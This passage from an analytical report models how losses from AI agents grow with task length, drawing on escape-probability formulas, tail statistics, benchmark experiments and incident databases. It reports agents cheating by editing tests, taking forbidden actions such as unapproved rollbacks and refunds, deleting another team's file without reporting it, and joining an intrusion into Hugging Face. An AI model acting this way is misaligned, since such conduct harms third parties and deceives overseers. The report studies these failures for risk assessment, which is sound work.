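Bouke gives an example with ten attempts, no safe stopping and no monitor. One agent has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt. Another has a 10% chance of each. Within ten attempts, the first agent has about a 9.2% chance of escaping and the second has about a 44.6% chance. With unlimited attempts, each would have a 50% chance. The first looks about five times safer because 82% of its runs are still going when the test ends. Safety tests with a low limit on attempts can therefore understate the risk of longer runs.

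Impossible tasks are especially risky in this model. If an agent can't complete the task, never stops and has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. Adding a 4% chance of stopping safely on each attempt reduces that to 20%, even though the chance of escaping on each attempt is still 1%. Longer tasks could raise the risk by giving an agent more attempts and by containing more steps that it can't complete within its authority. Greater ability lowers the risk on possible tasks, because an agent that finishes sooner has less time to escape.

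Bouke also splits the chance of escape in two:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action, and b is the chance that the attempt takes effect, which Bouke calls the boundary yield. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action, but only three succeeded. With weaker permissions, many more of those attempts could have succeeded. However, a and b don't cleanly separate the agent's behavior from its surroundings, because an agent may try something different after being blocked.

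Halving either factor halves e, which can lower the risk of an escape with less effect on task completion than limiting attempts. For the agent with a 1% chance of completion and a 1% chance of escape per attempt, the operator could keep the probability of an escape below 5% by allowing only five attempts, but this would cut the chance of completing the task from about 9% to 5%. If the operator instead kept all ten attempts and tightened permissions so that half as many out-of-scope attempts took effect, the probability of an escape would still fall below 5%, and the chance of completion would stay at about 9%.

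With N independent agents that share no information, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F(K))^N. For ten agents with a 9.2% chance each, this is about 62%. A single agent allowed 100 attempts would have a 43% chance. The probability is lower because the single agent's run ends as soon as it completes the task, while each of the ten agents gets its own chance.

Independence is a strong assumption, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same moment, and agents facing the same impossible task may all look for the same way around it. The probability that at least one of the ten escapes could be from 9% to about 92%, depending on how closely their behavior is linked. Strong links make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but several agents may fail together when something does.

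None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited reported everything needed to estimate the formula's inputs. The formula also assumes that the chances stay constant, which is doubtful because an agent may behave differently after repeated failures or if it knows how many attempts remain. An escape may be trivial or ruinous, so forecasting losses also requires a model of their size.

### The largest of many losses

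Heavy-tailed losses are often modelled with a power law:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a, for any x of at least m

L is the loss from one harmful failure, m is the smallest loss counted, and a is the tail exponent, which is unrelated to Bouke's a. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely if a is 1 and a hundredth as likely if a is 2.

A natural measure of the typical maximum of N losses is the amount that one loss in N exceeds, which is m × N^(1/a). If the losses are independent, the largest exceeds this amount about 63% of the time. Ten times as many losses make the typical maximum 10 times larger if a is 1 and about 3.2 times larger if a is 2.

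The worst plausible failure is further out in the tail. If q is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and q is small, it is approximately m × (N/q)^(1/a). Moving to a 1% standard therefore has about the same effect as looking at the typical maximum of a hundred times as many failures. With m set at $1,000:

| Harmful failures a year | Tail exponent | Typical maximum | Worst plausible failure, 1% chance of exceeding |
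|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | $32,000 | $315,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | $10 million | $1 billion |

The exponent affects the worst plausible failure far more than the number of failures does. With 1,000 failures, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 multiplies the worst plausible failure by more than 300. Public incident reports rarely give the size of losses, so we can't yet tell from them which exponent is closer to the truth, or whether a power law fits at all. If the tail were exponential, which is much thinner, and the average loss were $1,000, the typical maximum would rise only from $6,900 to $9,200 as failures increased from 1,000 to 10,000.

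A power law also has no upper limit, and with an exponent of 1 or less its average is infinite, but what an agent can reach limits real losses. If a payment system caps the loss from any one failure at C, the worst plausible failure becomes the smaller of C and m × (N/q)^(1/a). With a $50,000 cap, every worst plausible failure in the table would be $50,000, and more failures would not raise it, as with the daily cap in the refund example.

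Wider authority undoes that protection by raising the cap. Where the cap limits the loss, raising it tenfold can make the worst plausible failure up to ten times as large. Wider authority can also make every failure larger, as when a company moves an agent from small customer accounts to accounts ten times the size. All losses, including the worst plausible one, then grow tenfold, whatever the exponent a. If a is 2, a hundred times as many failures would be needed to increase the worst plausible loss by the same amount.

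Capping each agent's loss can still allow a large combined loss. If one faulty update sends 200 agents to their $50,000 caps on the same day, the company loses $10 million. A model that assumes agents fail independently would underestimate the probability of this loss, because it treats the event as 200 separate failures. A company that relies on caps therefore also needs to limit the total loss across all agents that share a model, a set of instructions or a credential.

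### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate the exponent and the other features of the tail by extrapolating from smaller events, rather than waiting for large losses. Researchers have applied it to language models, mostly to forecast how likely a model is to give a harmful answer.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why this is necessary in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

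In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a method that gives each test prompt a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response. A tester can then learn from near misses even if no response in the test was harmful. The tester plots each of the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fits a straight line, and extends the line to forecast the highest score among many more prompts.

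The same approach could in principle estimate the tail exponent of agent losses. If losses follow a power law, a plot of log P(L > x) against log x is a straight line with slope −a. A researcher would need a representative set of failures, with the actual loss for each or, for near misses, a good estimate of the potential loss.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improved the risk scores. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so one safe answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe. When tested once on each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once.

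Testing every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They then used these estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share p of prompts has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds it is 1 − p^n. They reliably predicted the worst-case risk in 70% of a set of 7,725 prompts from the other 30%. This test was fairly easy because the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides.

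The straight-line method did worse when Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of more than 60.

They identify two assumptions that can fail. The tail may not continue in a straight line, and if it is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. The test set may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, and then no forecast based only on the test scores can reliably predict it. They propose training the model so that its common failures give better information about its rare ones. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

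Missing cases are the more serious problem for agents on longer tasks. As tasks get longer, people delegate kinds of work that earlier tests didn't include, and the largest losses may come from that new work. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, so their evidence doesn't cover an agent's actions over many hours. Extreme value methods may become useful for agents doing a stable kind of work, such as processing refunds, but forecasts for newly delegated work are likely to be too low.

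### Reliability, volume and authority together

The models can be combined. Let T be the number of tasks in a year and f the chance that a task ends in a harmful failure. The number of harmful failures is then T × f, and the worst plausible failure, W, is approximately:

W = the smaller of C and m × (T × f / q)^(1/a)

Suppose a company's agents did 100,000 tasks last year and one task in 1,000 caused harm, making 100 harmful failures. The smallest loss was $1,000 and the tail exponent was 2. The average loss was then $2,000 per failure, or $2 per task, and the worst plausible failure at the 1% standard was about $100,000.

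This year the agents are ten times as reliable, so only one task in 10,000 causes harm. The company responds by giving them 30 times as many tasks and access to accounts five times as large. The agents now cause 300 harmful failures, which cost five times as much on average. The average loss per task has halved, to $1, but the worst plausible loss from a single failure has risen to about $860,000. With an exponent of 1, it would have risen 15-fold. If an enforced cap had limited the loss in both years, and the company had raised it fivefold along with the accounts, the worst plausible loss would have risen fivefold.

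Assuming a tenfold gain in reliability may be too generous. In Ord's formula, and in Hamilton's version of it, the chance of success depends on the task's length as a fraction of the agent's horizon. An agent with a 27-hour horizon is therefore as likely to fail a 27-hour task as an agent with a 50-minute horizon is to fail a 50-minute one. If the tasks people delegate lengthen as fast as horizons grow, the failure rate per task doesn't fall. If the share of failures that do harm also stayed the same, the company would have 3,000 harmful failures this year, and the worst plausible one would cost about $2.7 million, 27 times as much as last year's.

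Better agents can also reduce the worst plausible failure. If the company had kept the same tasks and accounts, the tenfold gain in reliability would have cut the worst failure by a factor of about three with an exponent of 2, or ten with an exponent of 1. Whether the worst failure grows with longer horizons therefore depends mostly on how much more work and authority people give agents as they improve.

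## Experiments on long tasks and harmful actions

Controlled tests can help estimate three inputs to the models above: how often agents fail as tasks get longer, how often they take out-of-scope actions, and how much damage they can do. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by extending the same tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. In operating-system and database tasks, the researchers inserted steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check. In web tasks and simulated robot tasks, they joined several short tasks into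 one.

Researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in over 3,100 runs on more than 700 tasks. As they lengthened the tasks, success rates generally held steady or fell slowly over the first few extensions, then collapsed. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks lasted longer. Robot tasks became much harder almost at once. An agent might reliably move one block but fail completely when a task needed three steps in sequence.

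A constant failure rate would produce the biggest drop at the start, so a plateau followed by a collapse suggests that the failure rate rises as a task gets longer. Hamilton found the opposite in METR's data. One possible reason is that HORIZON's added steps often depend on earlier ones, so an early error can spoil everything after it. The extensions also don't all add the same number of actions, so the curve's shape is weak evidence about the failure rate per action. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably collapse at longer task lengths.

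Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, grouped 396 tasks by how long they would take a person. Each group had equal numbers of software, web research and document-processing tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 runs. These are the success rates in the standard setup:

| Human time | Mean of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
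|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 93% | 25% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 93% | 9% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 85% | 2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 80% | 8% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but they treat the tasks in the third group as four times as long as those in the first. Measured by how long they take a human, those tasks are at least six times as long. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the tasks in the first group, so a constant failure rate would predict at most 64% in the third, where it achieved 85%. When task length is measured in human time, the model's results fit a falling failure rate, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks, better than a rising failure rate.

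The kind of work affected agents' scores more than the time a person would need for the task. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The number of actions that depend on one another is therefore probably a better predictor of failure than human time, the measure used in METR's horizons.

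Khanal and colleagues also report that outcomes varied more on long tasks. For the four strongest models, the variance of success on tasks over 30 minutes was 2.4 to 2.6 times the variance on shorter ones. Most of that increase follows from the models' lower success rates on long tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it rises as p falls toward one half. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which would by itself raise the variance 2.4-fold, compared with the measured 2.6.

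The paper describes this ratio as run-to-run variability, but its formula compares different tasks, not repeated runs of one task. The ratio therefore can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same sixth of its tasks from one that has a one-in-six chance of failing each task. The first agent would repeat the same failure, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, while the second could pass a short trial and fail later.

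Khanal and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool use becomes disorganized. DeepSeek V3 had them in 4% of runs on the shortest tasks and 19% on the longest. However, their threshold amounts to using at least four different tools in five calls, which a complicated task might require. They also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, so some failures on long tasks may reflect those limits.

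In both studies, agents fail more often on longer tasks, but neither study measures how much harm the failures cause. For example, an agent that gives up halfway through a report gets the same score as one that deletes the report.

### When an agent loses its rules

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent counted harmful actions directly. They gave five models ordinary business tasks in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox, preparing a refund or rolling back a software update. Every task could be completed using only permitted actions, and nobody tried to trick the agent. A run counted as a violation only if an unauthorized action took effect.

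The researchers varied three things. They added pressure, such as an approaching release deadline. They replaced the agent's history with a summary that described its progress but left out what it was forbidden to do. And partway through some tasks, they gave it a tool that could carry out a forbidden action. The first 1,200 runs covered every combination across six kinds of work:

| Rules visible to the agent | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
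|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't carry out an action that its environment doesn't offer. They still illustrate why permissions matter, since removing the forbidden action prevented violations even when the agent had lost its rules. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

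The researchers then tested the agents on ten new kinds of work, with the rules missing, the forbidden action possible and the pressure high. The agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. They rolled back live software without approval every time, and paid refunds without authority about half the time. When the researchers restored the rules and repeated the same tasks, the agents committed no violations in 250 runs.

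That is a large effect, but zero in 250 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. At that upper limit, an agent doing 1,000 such tasks a year would still break the rules about a dozen times. In the first six kinds of work, agents that could see the rules broke them in 9% of the runs where they were able to break them.

Agents can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems summarize the earlier history to make room, and a long task may need many summaries. Ying and colleagues found no violations in 100 runs when the summaries kept the rules, compared with a violation rate of 87% when the summaries left them out. They chose the four kinds of work with the highest violation rates for this comparison, so the 87% is not typical.

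They removed the rules on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary summaries omit them. If each summary had a 2% chance of dropping a crucial rule, and later summaries never restored it, about a third of agents would have lost the rule after 20 summaries. The true rate could be far lower, particularly if the software stores rules separately and adds them back after each summary, as Ying and colleagues recommend.

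On very long tasks, keeping a rule in an agent's context may not be enough to make the agent follow it. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a failed run in which an agent was told early on not to modify sensitive system files and later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. They list this kind of forgetting as mainly a problem of long tasks. Ying and colleagues did not vary how long agents worked after reading the rules, so their result of zero may not hold after hundreds of steps.

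### Impossible tasks and shortcuts

Agents also break visible rules when they have no permitted way to finish a task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them.

On one set of these tasks, based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers told agents they could flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. This experiment supports giving agents a way to stop safely, as does Bouke's model. But Bouke points out that the researchers didn't record handed-back tasks separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from agents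 using the option.

Agents don't reliably stop without such encouragement. In one benchmark that Bouke reviewed, researchers removed a tool that the task required. Agents carried on anyway in 24% to 74% of these impossible tasks, depending on which of nine models they used.

ImpossibleBench also compared small, self-contained programming problems with repairs that involved several files. When the researchers changed a single test to contradict the instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the small problems and 76% of the repairs. When the tests contradicted each other, strict instructions cut its cheating from over 85% to 1% on small problems, but only from 66% to 54% on repairs. Automated monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on small problems and 42% to 65% on repairs.

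Length alone may not explain these gaps, because the two sets differ in more than size and agents had more tools for the repairs. Still, the larger and more realistic tasks had more cheating, weaker instructions and poorer detection. Poorer detection can increase losses even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because cheating may go unnoticed for longer.

Letting agents resubmit after feedback had a smaller effect, raising the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Bouke also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which research agents attempted more shortcuts over successive rounds of feedback. A longer task can give an agent more rounds of feedback, but these experiments did not measure whether the later shortcuts caused more damage.

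Agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. "Reward hacking" here means cheating to pass an automatic check. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before their team's shared record held any work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents who saw it still cheated.

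The habit carried over to new problems. Among agents given an empty record, 70% of those that had previously seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. Vaid varied exposure to cheating but not task length. The main implication for the worst plausible failure is that agents sharing a record don't fail independently.

Some of the newest models don't cheat often. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

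Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. But in Gray Swan's results, one of the most capable models available had the lowest rate, so greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to more cheating. GPT-5's 54% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure the improvement. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about 80 of 10,000 similar tasks.

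Only some of those failures would be trivial. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That team could lose an hour or a month, depending on whether it has a copy, and a cheating rate doesn't measure that difference.

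### Capacity for damage

An agent can do great damage even if it rarely goes out of scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Every model tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute warned that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant, because more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

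Some agents have already broken into real systems during tests. In the largest case Bouke reviewed, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents knew the intrusion was out of scope. Open internet access and an exposed or shared credential helped make the intrusion possible.

This intrusion weakens a common assumption about the worst case, that an agent can reach only what its operator meant it to reach. An estimate of the most an agent could destroy should therefore include systems it could plausibly break into, as well as those it has permission to use. However, one intrusion is little evidence of how often a deployed agent would attack anything, and tighter access controls might have prevented this one.

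### From test results to losses

Experiments like these are useful for comparing conditions. Ying and colleagues changed only whether agents could see the rules, so they could attribute the difference between 62% and zero to that change. The percentages transfer poorly to real companies, where forbidden actions may be harder to carry out and impossible tasks less common.

The stakes in a test are also staged, so a test could understate or overstate the danger. An agent that suspects this may act more carefully because it expects someone to check, or less carefully because it thinks nobody can get hurt. There is some evidence for the second possibility. Bouke notes that in three cases where Google's Gemini broke into real systems during tests, it stopped once it recognized that the target was real.

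Fixed limits on steps or attempts can also hide the risk of longer runs, as they did in Bouke's model. Of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing, and 58 did not record whether the agent stopped safely. Their results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens when a company removes the limit.

A test can also find no violations because its environment prevents them. In another study in Bouke's audit, agents made no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs, whether they used little or a lot of reasoning. Bouke suggests that the test environment blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have taken effect. The agents did probe the rules more often at the highest level of reasoning, which a count of completed violations would have missed.

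Most importantly for forecasting, these tests don't measure loss. Ying and colleagues count moving someone's meeting and permanently deleting records as one violation each. Suppose one agent wrongly moves meetings in 5% of runs, costing $100 each time, and another deletes records in 0.5% of runs, costing $1 million each time. The second agent has a tenth of the first's violation rate, but its expected loss is $5,000 per run, a thousand times the first's $5.

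None of the experiments described here both varies task length and scores the severity of the damage. HORIZON and the study by Khanal and colleagues vary length but score completion, while *The Missing Boundary* and ImpossibleBench count violations without varying length in a controlled way. Together they suggest that longer tasks create more opportunities for harm, but they do not establish how fast the harm from each failure grows.

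Researchers could test how task length affects failures by giving agents short and long versions of the same work, with the same permissions, and rating the harm from every unauthorized change. If severe failures occurred in 1% of short runs and 2% of long ones, a standard statistical test would need about 2,300 runs of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need more than 23,000 of each.

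## What incident databases show about autonomy and severity

Tests don't show how much harm real failures do, so researchers have also collected public reports of incidents. These reports rarely include the length of the agent's task. They more often show how much the agent was doing on its own, which is the closest substitute for task length in these collections.

### Realized harm by autonomy level

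To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required a retrievable source and a supporting quotation for each event. One person labelled the records and a second checked them with the first person's labels in view, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

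The autonomy analysis covers only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, sorted into four levels of autonomy. An assistant acts within an exchange that a user started, and an approval-gated copilot needs confirmation before it does anything consequential. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps within a delegated task. A fully autonomous agent keeps running without a person approving what it does.

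| Autonomy level | Records | With realized harm | Share with realized harm | Share from attacks or accidents in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 56% |

The share with realized harm rises steeply, but Kumar and colleagues do not attribute this to autonomy. Their main reason, shown in the last column, is how the events became public. Some did so because an attack or accident happened in real use, others because a researcher reported a weakness to the vendor or demonstrated one. In the full registry, 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents involved realized harm, compared with 5 of the 285 researchers' findings. This difference is expected, since a researcher who finds a flaw before anyone exploits it has no victim to report.

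Researchers' findings make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. The share of records with realized harm in each group therefore mostly reflects who reported the events. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Leaving it out raises the overall share with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares across all 487 records as if every autonomy level had the same mix of attacks, accidents and researchers' findings. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rose steadily. The 41% for approval-gated copilots depends on only three attacks and accidents. The recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If greater autonomy causes more accidents, accidents will make up a larger share of the records for more autonomous agents, and holding the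 mix constant will hide that effect.

The registry also doesn't count runs that ended without trouble, so it can't show whether fully autonomous agents have a higher rate of publicly known harm per run than assistants. It has 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents and 7 for assistants. If the agents had made a tenth as many runs as the assistants, their rate would be about 46 times as high. If they had made ten times as many, it would be less than half as high.

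The 54% figure for fully autonomous agents is the share of their published records that involved some harm. Even if that rate were reliable, it would not measure how severe the harm was, because realized harm is a yes-or-no label and an attack with thousands of victims gets one record, just like an accident with one victim. The registry's loss figures are too sparse to show severity, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish an agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 cases.

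The registry is more useful for finding causes of harm that tests don't cover. Of the 81 harmful records in the table, 34 involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker planting instructions. A company that relied on such tests would learn nothing about accidents during ordinary work.

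### The same failures at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked how the same kind of failure changes when an agent does more on its own. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They read the source reports and excluded 255 cases, such as those with no deployed agent or no actual failure, which left 695. They also checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 relevant records in total.

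Two of the researchers sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents by what had gone wrong, and revised their categories over more than 16 rounds until they had 12 "failure modes". They classed an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while people only delegated, approved or observed. They agreed almost perfectly about autonomy on 139 incidents that both coded separately. The full set had 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones.

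All 12 failure modes appeared at both low and high autonomy. In one, "no effective repair", the people affected cannot undo or correct a failure. In a low-autonomy case, Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the falsehood returned three days after its removal. In a high-autonomy case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system took another member off a waitlist and could not restore the person's place. The Copilot failure was a false statement that Microsoft could in principle correct, while the booking agent changed the waitlist place of someone who had never dealt with it.

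Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy changes how far a failure reaches and whether anyone can undo it. But neither is the same as severity. The loss of the place on the waitlist was irreversible and affected an outsider, but the false accusations probably did much more harm.

The researchers did not score the size of losses. They did count how often each mode occurred, and these six are the most relevant to the worst plausible failure:

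| Failure mode | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | 1% | 22% |
| Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 4% | 12% |
| No effective repair | 5% | 8% |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 6% | 7% |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Error goes unnoticed until it affects later actions or people | 25% | 16% |

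The largest difference is in whether people had time to intervene. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every step has more chances to stop the next one. The two levels did not differ in how often agents went beyond what users had delegated. Unnoticed errors made up a smaller share of incidents at high autonomy. Longer unattended time should make such errors more common, but a database can't include the ones that nobody ever notices.

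Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences. Their incidents date from 2016 to 2026, with the high-autonomy ones mostly from the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The study is also not independent of the registry, because Kumar and colleagues searched incident databases too. The study and the registry both include the Replit database deletion, for example.

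### Incidents per unit of use

Neither collection includes a measure of use, so neither can show whether failures are becoming rarer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to add one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), and they argue that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses are growing. The calculations come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

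The company built an incident index from four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, safety disclosures from OpenAI, and safety disclosures from Anthropic. Its usage index combined the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on access to models, which it counted twice. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

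The company then repeated the calculation without one or two of the series, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only when the company removed both the public incidents and the lawsuits, leaving the AI developers' own disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute part of that rise to missing data from 2023. Only one comparison uses a single developer's figures for both incidents and use, and it covers OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth.

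Removing series this way tests whether the result depends on any one of them, but not whether they measure agent failures. In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which breaks down 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, and the lawsuits from what appears to be the same litigation database that Trout and colleagues used. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

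That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, including any failures by agents. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that deploy AI barely register in the figures. The developers' disclosures don't provide the missing data, because they mostly cover misuse by customers, such as accounts banned by Anthropic and child abuse material reported by the companies. The incident index therefore mainly tracks deepfakes, copyright disputes and misuse, and an agent wrongly deleting a database would be a rare entry.

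The index of use has a similar problem. It mostly describes consumers talking to chatbots, and the amount of text processed is a poor guide to the number of tasks. An agent might process a hundred times as much text on a long task as on a short one. If people switched from the short tasks to the long ones and the failure rate per task stayed the same, failures per unit of text would fall by 99%.

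Growing underreporting could also produce the trend. If incidents per unit of use had stayed constant, actual incidents would have risen 19-fold while recorded ones rose 3.8-fold, so the share recorded would have fallen by about 80%. That is a large fall in two years, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. Their figures make it likely that chatbot use has grown faster than publicly known harm, but are weak evidence that agents are failing less often per task.

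Even if the rate really fell, the worst plausible failure could still have grown, because the total number of incidents rose. Under the power-law model described earlier, 3.8 times as many harmful failures would make the worst plausible failure about 1.9 times as severe if the tail exponent is 2, or 3.8 times as severe if it is 1.

### Evidence that losses are getting larger

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing, based on a series of cases rather than a dataset. The first is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful death suits over chatbots, and Trout and colleagues suggest each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.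 Their last example is Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

None of these cases shows that losses from agents have grown. The lawsuits concern things that AI systems told people, not actions the systems took, and the amounts are allegations or guesses about settlements. The Mythos example concerns damage a model could do, which matters for forecasting but isn't an actual loss.

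The rise also looks steeper because Trout and colleagues' series starts with a disputed refund. Wang and colleagues studied a case from 2018 in which an Australian telecommunications company's software repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake, allegedly at a cost of millions. Trout and colleagues had reason to leave that case out, since they are writing about newer, general-purpose AI, but a series that covered all kinds of automated systems from 2018 onward would not have started with such a minor incident.

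Trout and colleagues also cite research that found AI models' capabilities improving faster than their reliability. This is a good reason to expect larger losses if companies delegate more important work based on what agents can do at their best, but it doesn't show how much larger. According to the report's appendix, its ratio of incidents to use doesn't show how losses are distributed. The named cases can't show this either.

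### Losses that never reach a database

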